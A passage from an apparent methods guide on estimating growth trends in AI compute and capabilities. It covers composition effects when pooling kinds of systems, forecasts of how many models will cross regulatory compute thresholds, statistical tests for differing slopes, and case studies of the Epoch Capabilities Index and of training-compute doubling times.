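within-group slope + gap between kinds / years between arrivals

In that example, the slope falls from 1.0 OOM a year to 0.75 if new kinds arrive every eight years instead of every four.

Nordhaus's data cover 253 devices but only seven stages, which leaves six arrivals from which to estimate how often a new kind of machine takes over. If arrivals are random with a steady average rate, six of them are compatible with a true rate anywhere from a little over a third to a little over twice the observed one. The usual confidence interval for the pooled slope leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the devices as independent observations.

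It is also unclear what counts as the arrival of a new kind of system. Nordhaus's last stage, the microprocessor, began in 1971 and was still current when the study came out 36 years later. Computing kept improving during that time because microprocessors improved. Someone who treats graphics processors (GPUs) as a separate kind of machine would count another arrival in the same history.

The choice of systems matters for forecasts of how much computing a dollar will buy. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a curve to more than a century of machines and gets a current doubling time of about 0.93 years, and falling. Recent studies, which mostly cover GPUs, get more than two years. The post attributes the difference to those studies' narrow window, which captures a single technology on its own S-curve. Over ten years, doubling every 0.93 years multiplies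 computing per dollar by about 1,700, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. The larger gain would require GPUs to be replaced, or changed beyond recognition, fairly soon. That may happen, but the fit to a century of older machines is weak evidence of when. For a forecast two or three years ahead, the slope within the current technology is probably the better guide.

### Counting models above a legal threshold

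Choosing between two slopes is not enough to answer some questions, such as how many models will cross a regulatory compute threshold. A regulator needs that count to plan its staffing. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

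The growth rate of the frontier (the largest models at a given date) shows when the first model will cross the threshold, but not how many will follow. The trend for the typical model shows roughly when half of new models will be above the threshold, but that may be years after the regulator needs an answer. The number of models above the threshold depends on how many there are at each level of compute between the threshold and the frontier.

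Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, built a forecast in three steps.

1. They projected the total compute for AI work, including both training and use, with median growth of about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold.
2. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and drew models at random until they had used it up.

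In the last step, models of size *m* or smaller use a share *m*ᵏ of the year's training compute, where *m* is a fraction of the largest model's size that year and *k* is close to 1. When *k* is exactly 1, models within one order of magnitude of the largest use 90% of the compute, those in the next order of magnitude down use 9%, and so on. Each order of magnitude uses a tenth of the compute of the one above it, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so every order of magnitude contains the same number of models.

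That number depends on how concentrated training is. If the largest model uses a share *L* of the year's training compute, there are about 2.3/*L* models in each order of magnitude, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. With *M* for the compute of the largest model and *T* for the threshold,

new models above the threshold in a year ≈ (2.3/*L*) × log₁₀(*M*/*T*)

The frontier's growth rate affects only the second factor. Kumar and Manning let *L* vary between 5% and 50%. In their worked example, each order of magnitude contains about 56 models when *L* is 5% and about 5 when it is 50%. So if the largest run is 100 times above the threshold, anywhere from ten to more than a hundred new models could exceed the threshold in a year.

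The formula also reproduces the shape of their forecast. The middle of their range for *L* on a log scale is about 16%, which gives 14 models per order of magnitude. Growth of 4.1-fold a year moves the frontier up by 0.61 orders of magnitude, so each year should bring about nine more new models above the threshold than the year before. Their median totals above 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of each year from 2024 to 2028 are 23, 45, 77, 117 and 165, so the yearly increases are 22, 32, 40 and 48. The total accelerates, but more slowly than an exponential, so a log-linear fit to the early counts would overshoot.

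If the threshold moves with the frontier, *M*/*T* stays constant and the growth rate drops out. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year throughout 2025–2028 that are within one order of magnitude of the largest.

They also reran the forecast with different assumptions, which shows how much the distribution matters.

| Assumption | Median number above 10²⁵ FLOP, end of 2028 | Median number above 10²⁶ FLOP, end of 2028 |
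|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 | 81 |
| Total compute grows about 3.7-fold a year | 150 | 64 |
| Total compute grows about 4.9-fold a year | 195 | 101 |
| Training gets 70–90% of compute | 221 | 105 |
| Smaller models get more of the training compute (*k* between 0.5 and 0.7) | 359 | 113 |

Allocating more compute to smaller models more than doubles the forecast number of models above 10²⁵ but raises the number above 10²⁶ by only 40%. By 2028 the lower threshold is far below the forecast frontier, so the count above it depends mostly on models that a study of the frontier would leave out.

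Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead with the largest training run, which it projects from investment, chip price-performance and training time. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. The paper then projects the number of notable models released each year and assigns them amounts of training compute below the largest run, following the distribution since 2010. The two sets of projections for models above 10²⁶ FLOP are close at first and then diverge.

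| Date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% range) | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | |
| End of 2029 | | 235 |

Much of the gap probably comes from where the two methods put the smaller models. Kumar and Manning spread them about evenly over the orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 of 162 new models in 2030 have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. As the frontier advances, a fixed threshold falls further below it, into the range where most models are, and the count rises quickly. Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis fits this explanation, since the number of models near the frontier matters a great deal at first but very little by 2030, when the total number of models and their distribution matter more. Epoch AI's count for 2030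 ranges from 61 models in a conservative scenario to 528 in an aggressive one.

Both teams tested their methods on past data. Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would pass each of four thresholds in 2024, and missed by 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, it missed by 8.5. Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weaker test because they used those years to set their assumptions.

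Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which doesn't exactly match the set of models the law covers. The database includes most models near the frontier but misses many smaller ones. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were both notable and had a specific compute estimate. The true count two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier could therefore be four times the projection or more.

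The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the developer made R1 by further training V3, whereas guidelines for the EU Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Kumar and Manning note two limits on the Act's scope that could lower the count. It doesn't apply to models available only outside the EU, and it may not cover image and video generators. A regulator would have to adjust for these differences before using either forecast to decide how many people to hire.

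## Finding the groups and testing whether their slopes differ

Before fitting a line, the analyst lists the groupings that might matter. The list should contain only attributes that can be known before seeing the outcome. For training compute, these include the type of developer (company or university) and the domain (language, vision or games). For chips, they include the class of chip (gaming or data centre) and the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. A useful check is whether someone could record the attribute without knowing the compute or the price. "Large-scale" and "state of the art" fail this check because they describe the outcome.

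### Plotting the groups and the residuals

The next step is to plot each group in its own colour with its own line, and to compare the groups' dates as well as their slopes. If one group ends before the next begins, no statistical test can separate a difference between kinds of system from a change over time with these data.

The next step is to plot the residuals of the pooled line, which are the vertical distances from the line to the points, against date. In the earlier example, small systems from 2012 to 2018 and large ones from 2016 to 2022 both grew 0.5 OOM a year, but the pooled slope was 0.75. The small systems start 0.25 OOM above the pooled line and end 1.25 below it, while the large ones start 1.25 above it and end 0.25 below. Colouring the points by group shows two parallel lines, each falling 0.25 OOM a year, which is the size of the composition effect.

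| Residuals of the pooled line | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Each group is level, one above zero and one below | Same slope and similar dates. The pooled slope is right but the level is wrong for both groups |
| The groups fall (or rise) in parallel | Same slope, but the pooled line is too steep (or too shallow) |
| One group rises while another falls | The groups have different slopes |
| All groups are high at both ends and low in the middle | Growth sped up in every group |
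| The scatter widens or narrows over time | The usual F-tests and intervals are unreliable |

A curve in the residuals can have more than one cause. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how efficiently AI models choose machine-learning experiments, compared with human experts. When they fitted a single log-linear trend, the residuals were positive at both ends and negative in the middle. This could mean that all models started to improve faster, or that a new kind of model arrived and wasn't distinguished from the others.

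### Comparing three models

Plots suggest which groupings to test. For each one, fit three models of the logarithm *y* of the quantity at date *t*:

1. one line for everything, *y* = *a* + *bt*
2. a separate level for each group *k* and a common slope, *y* = *a*ₖ + *bt*
3. a separate level and slope for each group, *y* = *a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*t*

With two groups, these have two, three and four coefficients. A model with more coefficients always fits at least as well, so the question is whether it fits better by more than chance would produce. The F-test compares the residual sums of squares (RSS):

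F = [(RSS of simpler model − RSS of larger model) / extra coefficients] / [RSS of larger model / (*n* − coefficients in larger model)]

where *n* is the number of systems. If the simpler model is true, F should be around 1. Comparing one line with fully separate lines is called the Chow test, and for two groups its p-value has a short formula:

p = (RSS of separate lines / RSS of one line)^((*n* − 4)/2)

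With 30 systems, separate lines that reduce the RSS by 20% give p = 0.8¹³, or about 0.055.

A small p-value in the Chow test shows only that the groups don't share one line. The intermediate model, model 2, helps show whether they differ only in level or also in slope. If separate levels improve the fit a lot and separate slopes add little, the groups grow at the same rate, and model 2's common slope is the within-group slope. If separate slopes also help, no single growth rate describes the data, and each group needs its own forecast.

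The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares the same models in another way:

BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *p* ln *n*

where *p* is now the number of coefficients. Lower is better. By a common rule of thumb, a difference below 2 means little and one above 10 is strong evidence. BIC gets stricter as the data grow. With 100 systems it accepts an extra slope when the F-test's p-value is below about 0.04, and with 1,000 systems when it is below about 0.01. This is useful in large databases, where an F-test can flag differences too small to affect a forecast.

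For a forecaster, the most relevant comparison is cross-validation, which fits each model to part of the data and measures its errors on the rest. Leaving out systems at random mostly tests how well a line fills gaps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used an expanding window instead. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest data, predicted all later points, then added one observation and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, they chose the average error over the following six months as their main measure.

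All three methods can overstate the evidence when systems are related. Successive versions of one model share much of their design, so ten versions carry less information than ten unrelated models, but the formulas count them as ten independent models. Leaving out whole model families at a time in cross-validation helps.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Sometimes a residual plot shows two bands, but no column in the database explains them. Mixture regression estimates each group's line and the systems' group labels together. It assumes that each system belongs to group *k* with probability *π*ₖ and is scattered around that group's line with standard deviation *σ*ₖ.

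The usual algorithm starts from a guess at the lines and repeats two steps until the lines stop changing. It first calculates each system's probability of belonging to each group, which is proportional to *π*ₖ times the height of that group's bell curve at the system's position. It then refits each line with those probabilities as weights and updates *π*ₖ and *σ*ₖ.

Suppose two equally common groups have parallel lines 2 OOM apart, and a system lies 1.2 OOM above the lower line. If the scatter around each line is 0.5 OOM, the system has an 83% chance of belonging to the upper group. If the scatter is 1.2 OOM, the chance is only 57%, and most systems between the lines will be nearly as ambiguous. Mixture regression works well when the bands are tight and well separated, but people can also see those bands by eye.

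Different starting guesses can lead the algorithm to different answers, so one should run it many times and keep the best fit. If each group has its own *σ*ₖ, the algorithm can improve the measured fit without limit by shrinking one group onto two points, so it is safer to force all groups to share one value. BIC can help choose the number of groups, but a single population with a long upper tail will often look like two groups, because two bell curves added together can approximate a skewed distribution. The groups are therefore a hypothesis, which becomes more credible if an attribute left out of the fit, such as the developer's budget, matches the labels.

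### Splitting by the outcome

Finding groups by separating the systems that lie far above the trend from the rest always produces two groups with a large gap between them, even when there is only one population.

Take 100 AI models from a single population. They all follow one trend in training compute, with normally distributed residuals that have a standard deviation *σ* of 1.2 OOM. Now label as "large" every model more than 0.76 standard deviations above the trend, the cut-off that Sevilla and colleagues set to match large-scale models they had first picked by eye. For a cut at *c* standard deviations,

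average residual above the cut = *σφ*(*c*) / (1 − *Φ*(*c*))

average residual below the cut = −*σφ*(*c*) / *Φ*(*c*)

where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve and *Φ* is the share of the population below the cut. At 0.76, *φ* is 0.299 and *Φ* is 0.776, so about 22% of the models count as large. They lie on average 1.34*σ* above the trend, or 1.60 OOM. The rest lie 0.38*σ* below it, or 0.46 OOM. The gap is 1.72*σ*, or 2.1 OOM, so the "large" models appear to use over a hundred times as much compute. Because the cut follows the trend, the lines through the two groups are parallel, which makes them look even more like two real populations.

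The gap is smallest when the cut is exactly on the trend, and it is still 1.6*σ*, or 1.9 OOM, so choosing another cut doesn't help. If the residuals were spread evenly over a band with the same standard deviation, instead of in a bell shape, the gap would still be 1.73*σ* wherever the cut fell.

The usual tests fail because they assume that the labels don't depend on the residuals, but here the residuals determine the labels. The split removes 51% of the residual variance, so with 100 models the F-statistic for separate levels is about 103 and BIC falls by 68. Cross-validation also fails if one labels each held-out model using its own compute. A valid version would label the model before its compute was known, and then the split's advantage would disappear.

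A histogram of the residuals is a better check. Two real populations that are far enough apart leave a dip between them, while a cut through a single population falls where residuals are common. At 0.76 standard deviations from the mean, a normal curve is still at 75% of its peak height.

Splitting systems at a fixed threshold, such as 10²³ FLOP, instead makes both groups seem to grow more slowly than the population they came from. Around the date when the trend crosses the threshold, each group's average rises at only 36% of the population's rate, because the threshold cuts off the bottom of the upper group and the top of the lower one.

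A forecast of the largest training run should still use only the largest runs, but the gap between them and the others is not evidence that they are a separate kind of system.

### Small groups and many splits

A legitimate grouping can leave too few systems in each group to estimate its slope precisely. The standard error of a group's slope is the standard deviation of its residuals divided by the square root of its squared spread in dates. For the earlier groups of seven systems, whose squared spread is 28, residuals with a standard deviation of 1.2 OOM would give a standard error of 0.23 OOM a year and a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.58. A measured slope of 0.5 OOM a year would then be compatible with anything from no growth to more than tenfold growth a year.

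Real data have this problem too. Among the AI models that Sevilla and colleagues collected from 2009 to 2022, the 36 language models have a slope of 0.7 OOM a year, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.0. The 13 game-playing models have a slope of 0.8, with an interval of 0.0 to 1.1. These intervals are easier to read as slopes than as doubling times. As a doubling time, the second interval runs from −4.1 to 35.5 months, because a slope near zero implies a very long doubling time and a negative slope implies a negative one.

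Differences between slopes are even harder to detect. With the same scatter and seven years of data, an 80% chance of distinguishing a slope of 0.3 OOM a year from one of 0.5 requires about 20 systems a year in each group, or 280 in total. Few datasets in this field are that large, so a test that finds no difference is weak evidence that the slopes are equal. Partial pooling, which pulls the slopes of small groups towards the common slope, is therefore often better than treating the slopes as identical or unrelated.

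Trying many groupings creates the opposite risk. If there are no real groups, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" split, and twenty have a 64% chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests corrects for this, as long as that number includes groupings that were tested but left out of the paper.

Searching for the date when a trend changed means testing many possible splits. *Phase spaces of phase spaces* (2026) notes that the Chow test requires a date chosen in advance, while later methods by Andrews and by Bai and Perron allow for unknown dates. *Topological Signatures of Imperial Stress* (2026), a study of Roman-era trade, takes its two main test dates, 260 and 310 CE, from the historical record to avoid inflating the significance.

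Correcting for the search for a break date can raise the p-value substantially. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the Chow F-statistic at every release date that left at least three models on each side, and took the largest value. To see how large it could get by chance, they repeated the whole search on 3,000 artificial series with no break. On their main measure, the computing time that experts need to reach a score divided by the time the AI model needs, the largest F was 26.5 (p < 0.001), and the doubling time fell from 14 months to 3 in December 2025. On the quality of the final result, the largest F was 7.2, which would give p = 0.008 with 17 models and a date chosen in advance. After correcting for the search, they got p = 0.12 and kept the single trend.

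The interval for the new doubling time ran from 1.7 to 5.0 months when the break date could vary, and from 2.3 to 4.8 months when it was fixed. Many papers report only the fixed-date interval, which is narrower.

### How a change of mix can look like a bend

A trend can appear to speed up even when no kind of system is growing faster. In the example of small and large systems, both kinds grow by 0.5 OOM a year throughout. The average log compute of each year's systems rises at the same rate at first, from 18 in 2012 to 19.5 in 2015. Large systems then join the data, and the small ones disappear after 2018. By 2019 the average is 23.5, so it has risen by 1.0 OOM a year since 2015. An analyst in 2019 would see a growth rate that had doubled, and a search for a break in the trend would probably find one.

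A real speed-up may continue, but one caused by a change of mix ends when the switch does, here in 2019. An analyst who can't wait to see whether the speed-up continues has to look at each kind of system separately before and after the apparent break, which is possible only if both kinds exist in both periods.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

This problem comes up in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a widely used measure of AI progress that combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index already rises roughly in a straight line, so nobody takes its logarithm, and slopes are in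 points per year.

One interpretation is that progress as a whole sped up. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected line segments to them. The best fit put the breakpoint at April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, an increase of about 90%. The statistical support is moderate. The bent line lowered BIC only from 50.4 to 47.0 compared with a straight line, and it had the lower BIC in about 80% of resampled datasets. Ho and colleagues had tested a similar detector on artificial data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

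The other interpretation is that there are two kinds of model, and the faster-improving kind took over the record from the slower-improving one. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, first appeared in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 shows the frontier rising 14 points a year since that release, against 6 for non-reasoning models. In the expanding-window comparison, separate lines for the two kinds predicted best on three of four measures of capability, including the ECI. Epoch AI cautions that the two kinds can't be cleanly separated, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

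The choice between these readings affects forecasts. If there are two kinds, fast growth depends on continued progress in reasoning or on the arrival of something else. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applies this idea to the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. It models capability as the product of a base component and a reasoning component, each following an S-curve. The base component passes its steepest point in November 2024 and the reasoning component in June 2026, after which growth slows unless there is a new breakthrough. But every record-setting model in the paper's data after October 2024 is a reasoning model, so the paper has to infer the later course of the base component. The ECI shows no slowdown so far, having risen another 9.4 points in the seven months after the paper's data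 ended, slightly faster than 14 points a year.

#### Why the breakpoint comes too early

The bend seems to have come too early for reasoning models to have caused it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which ends before the first reasoning model was released. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, reports the same puzzle in METR's data. Across thousands of runs, each with a random fifth of the points removed, the median break date was April 2024.

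The breakpoint may be early because the two segments have to meet, whereas reasoning models started well above the others. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model, using data up to September 2026. The reasoning line is 4.7 points higher in September 2024 and rises 7.8 points a year faster, so the lines cross 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. Joined segments will therefore tend to bend near that date even if nothing changed until September, which means an early breakpoint doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause.

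#### Testing the two slopes

Epoch AI's later analysis includes 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning models, each the best of its kind when released. Applying the three statistical models above to its scores gives the following results.

| | All 23 models | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of one line (points a year) | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| Slope, non-reasoning models | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Slope, reasoning models | 14.2 | 14.2 |
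| BIC, one line | 64.7 | 39.9 |
| BIC, separate levels and a common slope | 51.7 | 12.7 |
| BIC, separate levels and slopes | 29.4 | 5.6 |

With all 23 models, the Chow test gives p = 0.00000003, and separate slopes are clearly better than a common one. That p-value is too small because successive records are not independent observations, but the evidence against a single line is still strong.

The size of the difference in slopes is much less certain. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost a year before the next non-reasoning model on the list, and accounts for 58% of the variance in that group's release dates. Without it, the non-reasoning slope rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. Most of the improvement in BIC then comes from the difference in level, which is about 5.6 points if the slopes are equal. Separate slopes still fit better (p = 0.004), but the reasoning slope is only 1.3 times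 the non-reasoning slope, instead of 2.2 times.

Leaving GPT-4 out isn't obviously right, since the long wait for a better model was real and the new starting point comes just after it. But the nine remaining non-reasoning models lie very close to a line rising almost 11 points a year, which suggests that progress had sped up by early 2024 even without reasoning models. Both readings are probably partly right, with some general acceleration and then a jump when reasoning models arrived.

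#### What data would separate the readings

In Epoch AI's data, all five overall records from GPT-4 until September 2024 belong to non-reasoning models, and all thirteen since then belong to reasoning models. Splitting these records by kind gives the same two groups as splitting them at that date, so both splits fit equally well, and more records won't settle which is right. Epoch AI also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, for simplicity, which leaves less than six months in which both groups have data.

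The most useful data would be scores for models released over several years, each tested with and without reasoning. The gap between the two scores should widen by about 8 points a year if reasoning models improve faster at the rate in Epoch AI's trend lines, and stay the same if reasoning gave a single jump. A few pairs in the index come close to this comparison.

| Pair | Date of reasoning version | Gap in score | Gap between Epoch AI's lines |
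|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | January 2025 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking | July 2025 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 15.1 | 17 |

The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs fit a constant gap of about 6 points, while the GPT-5.5 pair fits a widening one. The GPT-5.5 pair is weaker evidence because the two models share a name but may differ in more than reasoning. Three pairs from three developers are too few to show whether the gap is constant or widening, but a few dozen pairs could be enough.

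Scores for more models from 2022 and 2023 would also help by showing whether 6 points a year was the normal pace before 2024 or the result of one unusually early model. Results on tasks where reasoning training has had less effect would help too, since a general speedup should appear there as well. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be easy to miss.

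## Worked example: the compute used to train AI models

Three studies published between 2018 and 2022 measured the growth of training compute and found doubling times of 3.4 months, more than two years and about six months. The third study attributed the disagreement mainly to composition, because the first two had mixed ordinary models with a new kind of very large one. However, the choice of years and a handful of unusual systems matter about as much.

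### The first two estimates

The 3.4-month figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018), which estimates the compute used to train 15 well-known systems. The later systems differ from the earlier ones in kind as well as in size. One of the earliest is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that took two gaming GPUs less than a week to train. The latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Other systems on the chart translate text, recognise speech or search for better network designs. The estimate for one such search covers all 12,800 networks it tried, while the estimate for AlexNet covers a single network.

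The game-playing systems strongly affect the slope. OpenAI gives worked estimates for eleven of the 15 systems, and the 300,000-fold figure gives a twelfth, for AlphaGo Zero. A line through these twelve has a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to the published figure. DQN, which learned Atari games in 2013, used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet had a year earlier, so it lowers the early end of the line, while AlphaGo Zero raises the late end. Without these two systems, the doubling time is 4.1 months. Growth is then noticeably slower but still very fast, so OpenAI's main finding doesn't depend on them.

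Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* extended the chart to 2021 and found that the growth had almost stopped. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required an experiment about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

AlphaGo Zero comes near the end of OpenAI's data and at the start of Lyzhov's comparison, so it makes the first trend steeper and the second one flatter. The lines that Sevilla and colleagues later fitted to ordinary models reach about 10²⁰ FLOP at the end of 2017 and 1.4 × 10²¹ in mid-2020. AlphaGo Zero used more than 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of its time, and GPT-3 used about 200 times as much as an ordinary model in 2020. The compute used to train ordinary models kept growing throughout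 the three years in which the record barely moved.

### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems, set aside a few with unusually little compute, and split the rest into regular-scale and large-scale models. A model counts as large-scale if it dates from late 2015 or after and its log compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published at about the same time. To get confidence intervals, they refitted each line to 1,000 random resamples of the data. Each time, they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, because the estimates are uncertain by about that much.

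| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 |
| | Regular-scale | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2–7.8 |
| | Large-scale (from September 2015) | 7 | 3.0 | 2.1–3.5 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3–7.1 |
| | Regular-scale | 47 | 4.2 | 3.1–6.0 |
| | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 | 5.4–14.6 |
| 2016 to 2022 | All | 79 | 6.7 | 4.9–10.0 |
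| | Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 | 4.4–7.9 |
| | Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 | 7.9–25.6 |
| 2010 to 2022 | All | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 |
| | Regular-scale | 77 | 5.6 | 5.1–6.2 |

In the first period, which roughly matches the one OpenAI studied, adding seven large-scale models to the 24 regular-scale ones shortens the doubling time from 4.5 months to 3.7, which closes most of the gap with OpenAI's estimate of 3.4. From 2016 to 2022, pooling the two groups lengthens the doubling time, because the compute used to train large-scale models was by then growing more slowly than the compute used for the rest.

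Over the full twelve years, the doubling time is 5.6 months with or without the large-scale models, so pooling did not distort the slope. Adding a group that appears late and lies above the other systems normally steepens a pooled line. Here, however, about four fifths of all the systems date from 2016 or later, so the average date of the large-scale models is probably close to that of the whole dataset. The earliest large-scale models also lie furthest above the other systems, which partly offsets the effect of the group's late arrival.

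The pooled line shows about the right growth rate for all models, but its level fits neither group. It runs 2.5 to 3 times above the regular-scale line at both ends. In early 2022 it is still only a tenth as high as the large-scale line, so using it to predict the training compute of a typical large-scale model would give an answer ten times too low.

#### A whole that grows more slowly than its parts

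Splitting the data by date makes compute seem to have grown faster in both parts than it did overall. A single line through all the models from September 2012 to February 2022 has a doubling time of 5.7 months. When the same data are split at December 2017, the doubling time is 3.7 months in the first part and 4.5 months in the second.

This is a composition effect in which the groups are periods instead of kinds of system. The line for the first period ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the line for the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. Training runs did not shrink twentyfold in December 2017. AlphaGo Zero and its relatives pull up the end of the first line, and lines fitted to short stretches of noisy data often don't meet. With only regular-scale models, the drop between the two lines is still fivefold.

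A forecaster who fits only the most recent few years can therefore make a large error even without pooling different kinds of system. For regular-scale models, the doubling time is 4.2 months over the later period and 5.7 months over the whole period. Over five years, forecasts based on these two rates differ by a factor of about 13.

#### Choosing between the readings

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for their results. There may have been a single trend, with compute doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. Or large-scale models may have split off from the main trend in late 2015, while regular-scale models carried on as before. Either the longer period they studied or their separation of large-scale models is enough to explain why they found a different doubling time from OpenAI.

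They preferred two trends partly because two trends fit developments after 2017 better. Lyzhov had shown that OpenAI's single trend didn't continue. They also thought a sharp increase in funding explained the large-scale models. Rough outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar (a system that plays the video game StarCraft II) at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million.

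The first reason is fairly weak because Sevilla and colleagues drew up the two groups after seeing the data up to 2022, and an explanation built to fit those years gains little support from fitting them. The second is better evidence because one can find out a model's budget without looking at its compute. But they sorted the models by compute rather than budget, first by eye and then with a matching threshold, and such a cut creates a gap of about two orders of magnitude even in a single population.

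They wrote that they were not confident in the distinction, and they listed 13 systems that could reasonably go in either group, though the large-scale group had only about 20 members. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 standard deviations increases that group from 20 models to 32 but lengthens its doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6. The slope therefore doesn't depend much on the threshold. This can't show that there are two kinds of model, because each threshold sorts the models by their compute.

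The large-scale group doesn't look much like a single trend either. Its doubling time was 3.0 months up to December 2017 and 8.7 months after that, and the uncertainty intervals for the two estimates don't overlap. The first estimate comes from seven systems spanning just over two years, from the first AlphaGo to its descendant AlphaZero, so it may reflect one company's project more than a class of models.

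The two trends could not both have continued for long. In early 2022 the large-scale line was 30 times as high as the regular-scale line, but compute was doubling every 5.9 months for regular-scale models and every 10.7 months for large-scale ones. At those rates the lines would have crossed in about 2027, after which "large-scale" models would have used less compute than regular-scale ones. The large-scale slope seems to have changed quickly. Extended to December 2023, the large-scale line reaches 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out that month, used about 5 × 10²⁵. Part of this twentyfold gap, though probably not all of it, arises because the line follows a typical large model and Gemini Ultra was the largest.

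### How to define the frontier

Epoch AI updated the analysis in 2024, using 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010 instead of the original 98. The pooled trend was 4.1-fold growth a year up to May 2024, little changed from 4.4-fold up to 2022. But Epoch AI also replaced the definition of a large model, which made a big difference.

Under the new definition, a frontier model is one that was among the ten largest ever when it came out. The training compute of these models grew 5.3-fold a year. If Epoch AI had kept the old threshold of 0.76 standard deviations, the same data would have given 3.7-fold a year. Frontier compute therefore grows more slowly than the compute of notable models in general under the old definition, but faster under the new one. Over five years, the total growth implied by the two rates differs by a factor of six.

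| Models | Period | Growth factor a year | 90% interval | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 | 5.9 |
| Large-scale, old definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7 | 3.4–4.0 | 6.4 |
| Running top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 | 5.0 |
| Running top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 | 5.8 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 | 3.7 |
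| Running top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 | 5.2 |

Epoch AI prefers the new definition because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. The old threshold depends on the average and spread of all the models from about the same time, so recording more or fewer small models moves the cutoff for large ones. Adding a small model doesn't change a running top 10. Using a number other than 10 also has little effect on the result, since growth is between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year for every value from 5 to 20.

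A less obvious weakness of the running top 10 is that it becomes more selective as the database grows. An average model can easily be among the ten largest so far when few come out each year, but only extremely large ones qualify when there are hundreds.

A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the typical model's training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, individual models scatter normally around that trend with a standard deviation of 1.2 OOM, and the number of models recorded each year rises from 4 to 40 over fourteen years. On average, the largest of 4 models lies 1.03 standard deviations above the trend, and the largest of 40 lies 2.16 above it. This 1.36 OOM difference adds about 0.1 OOM a year to the growth of each year's largest model, raising it to 5.1-fold. That is close to the 5.3-fold Epoch AI measured, even though every model in the example comes from the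 same population.

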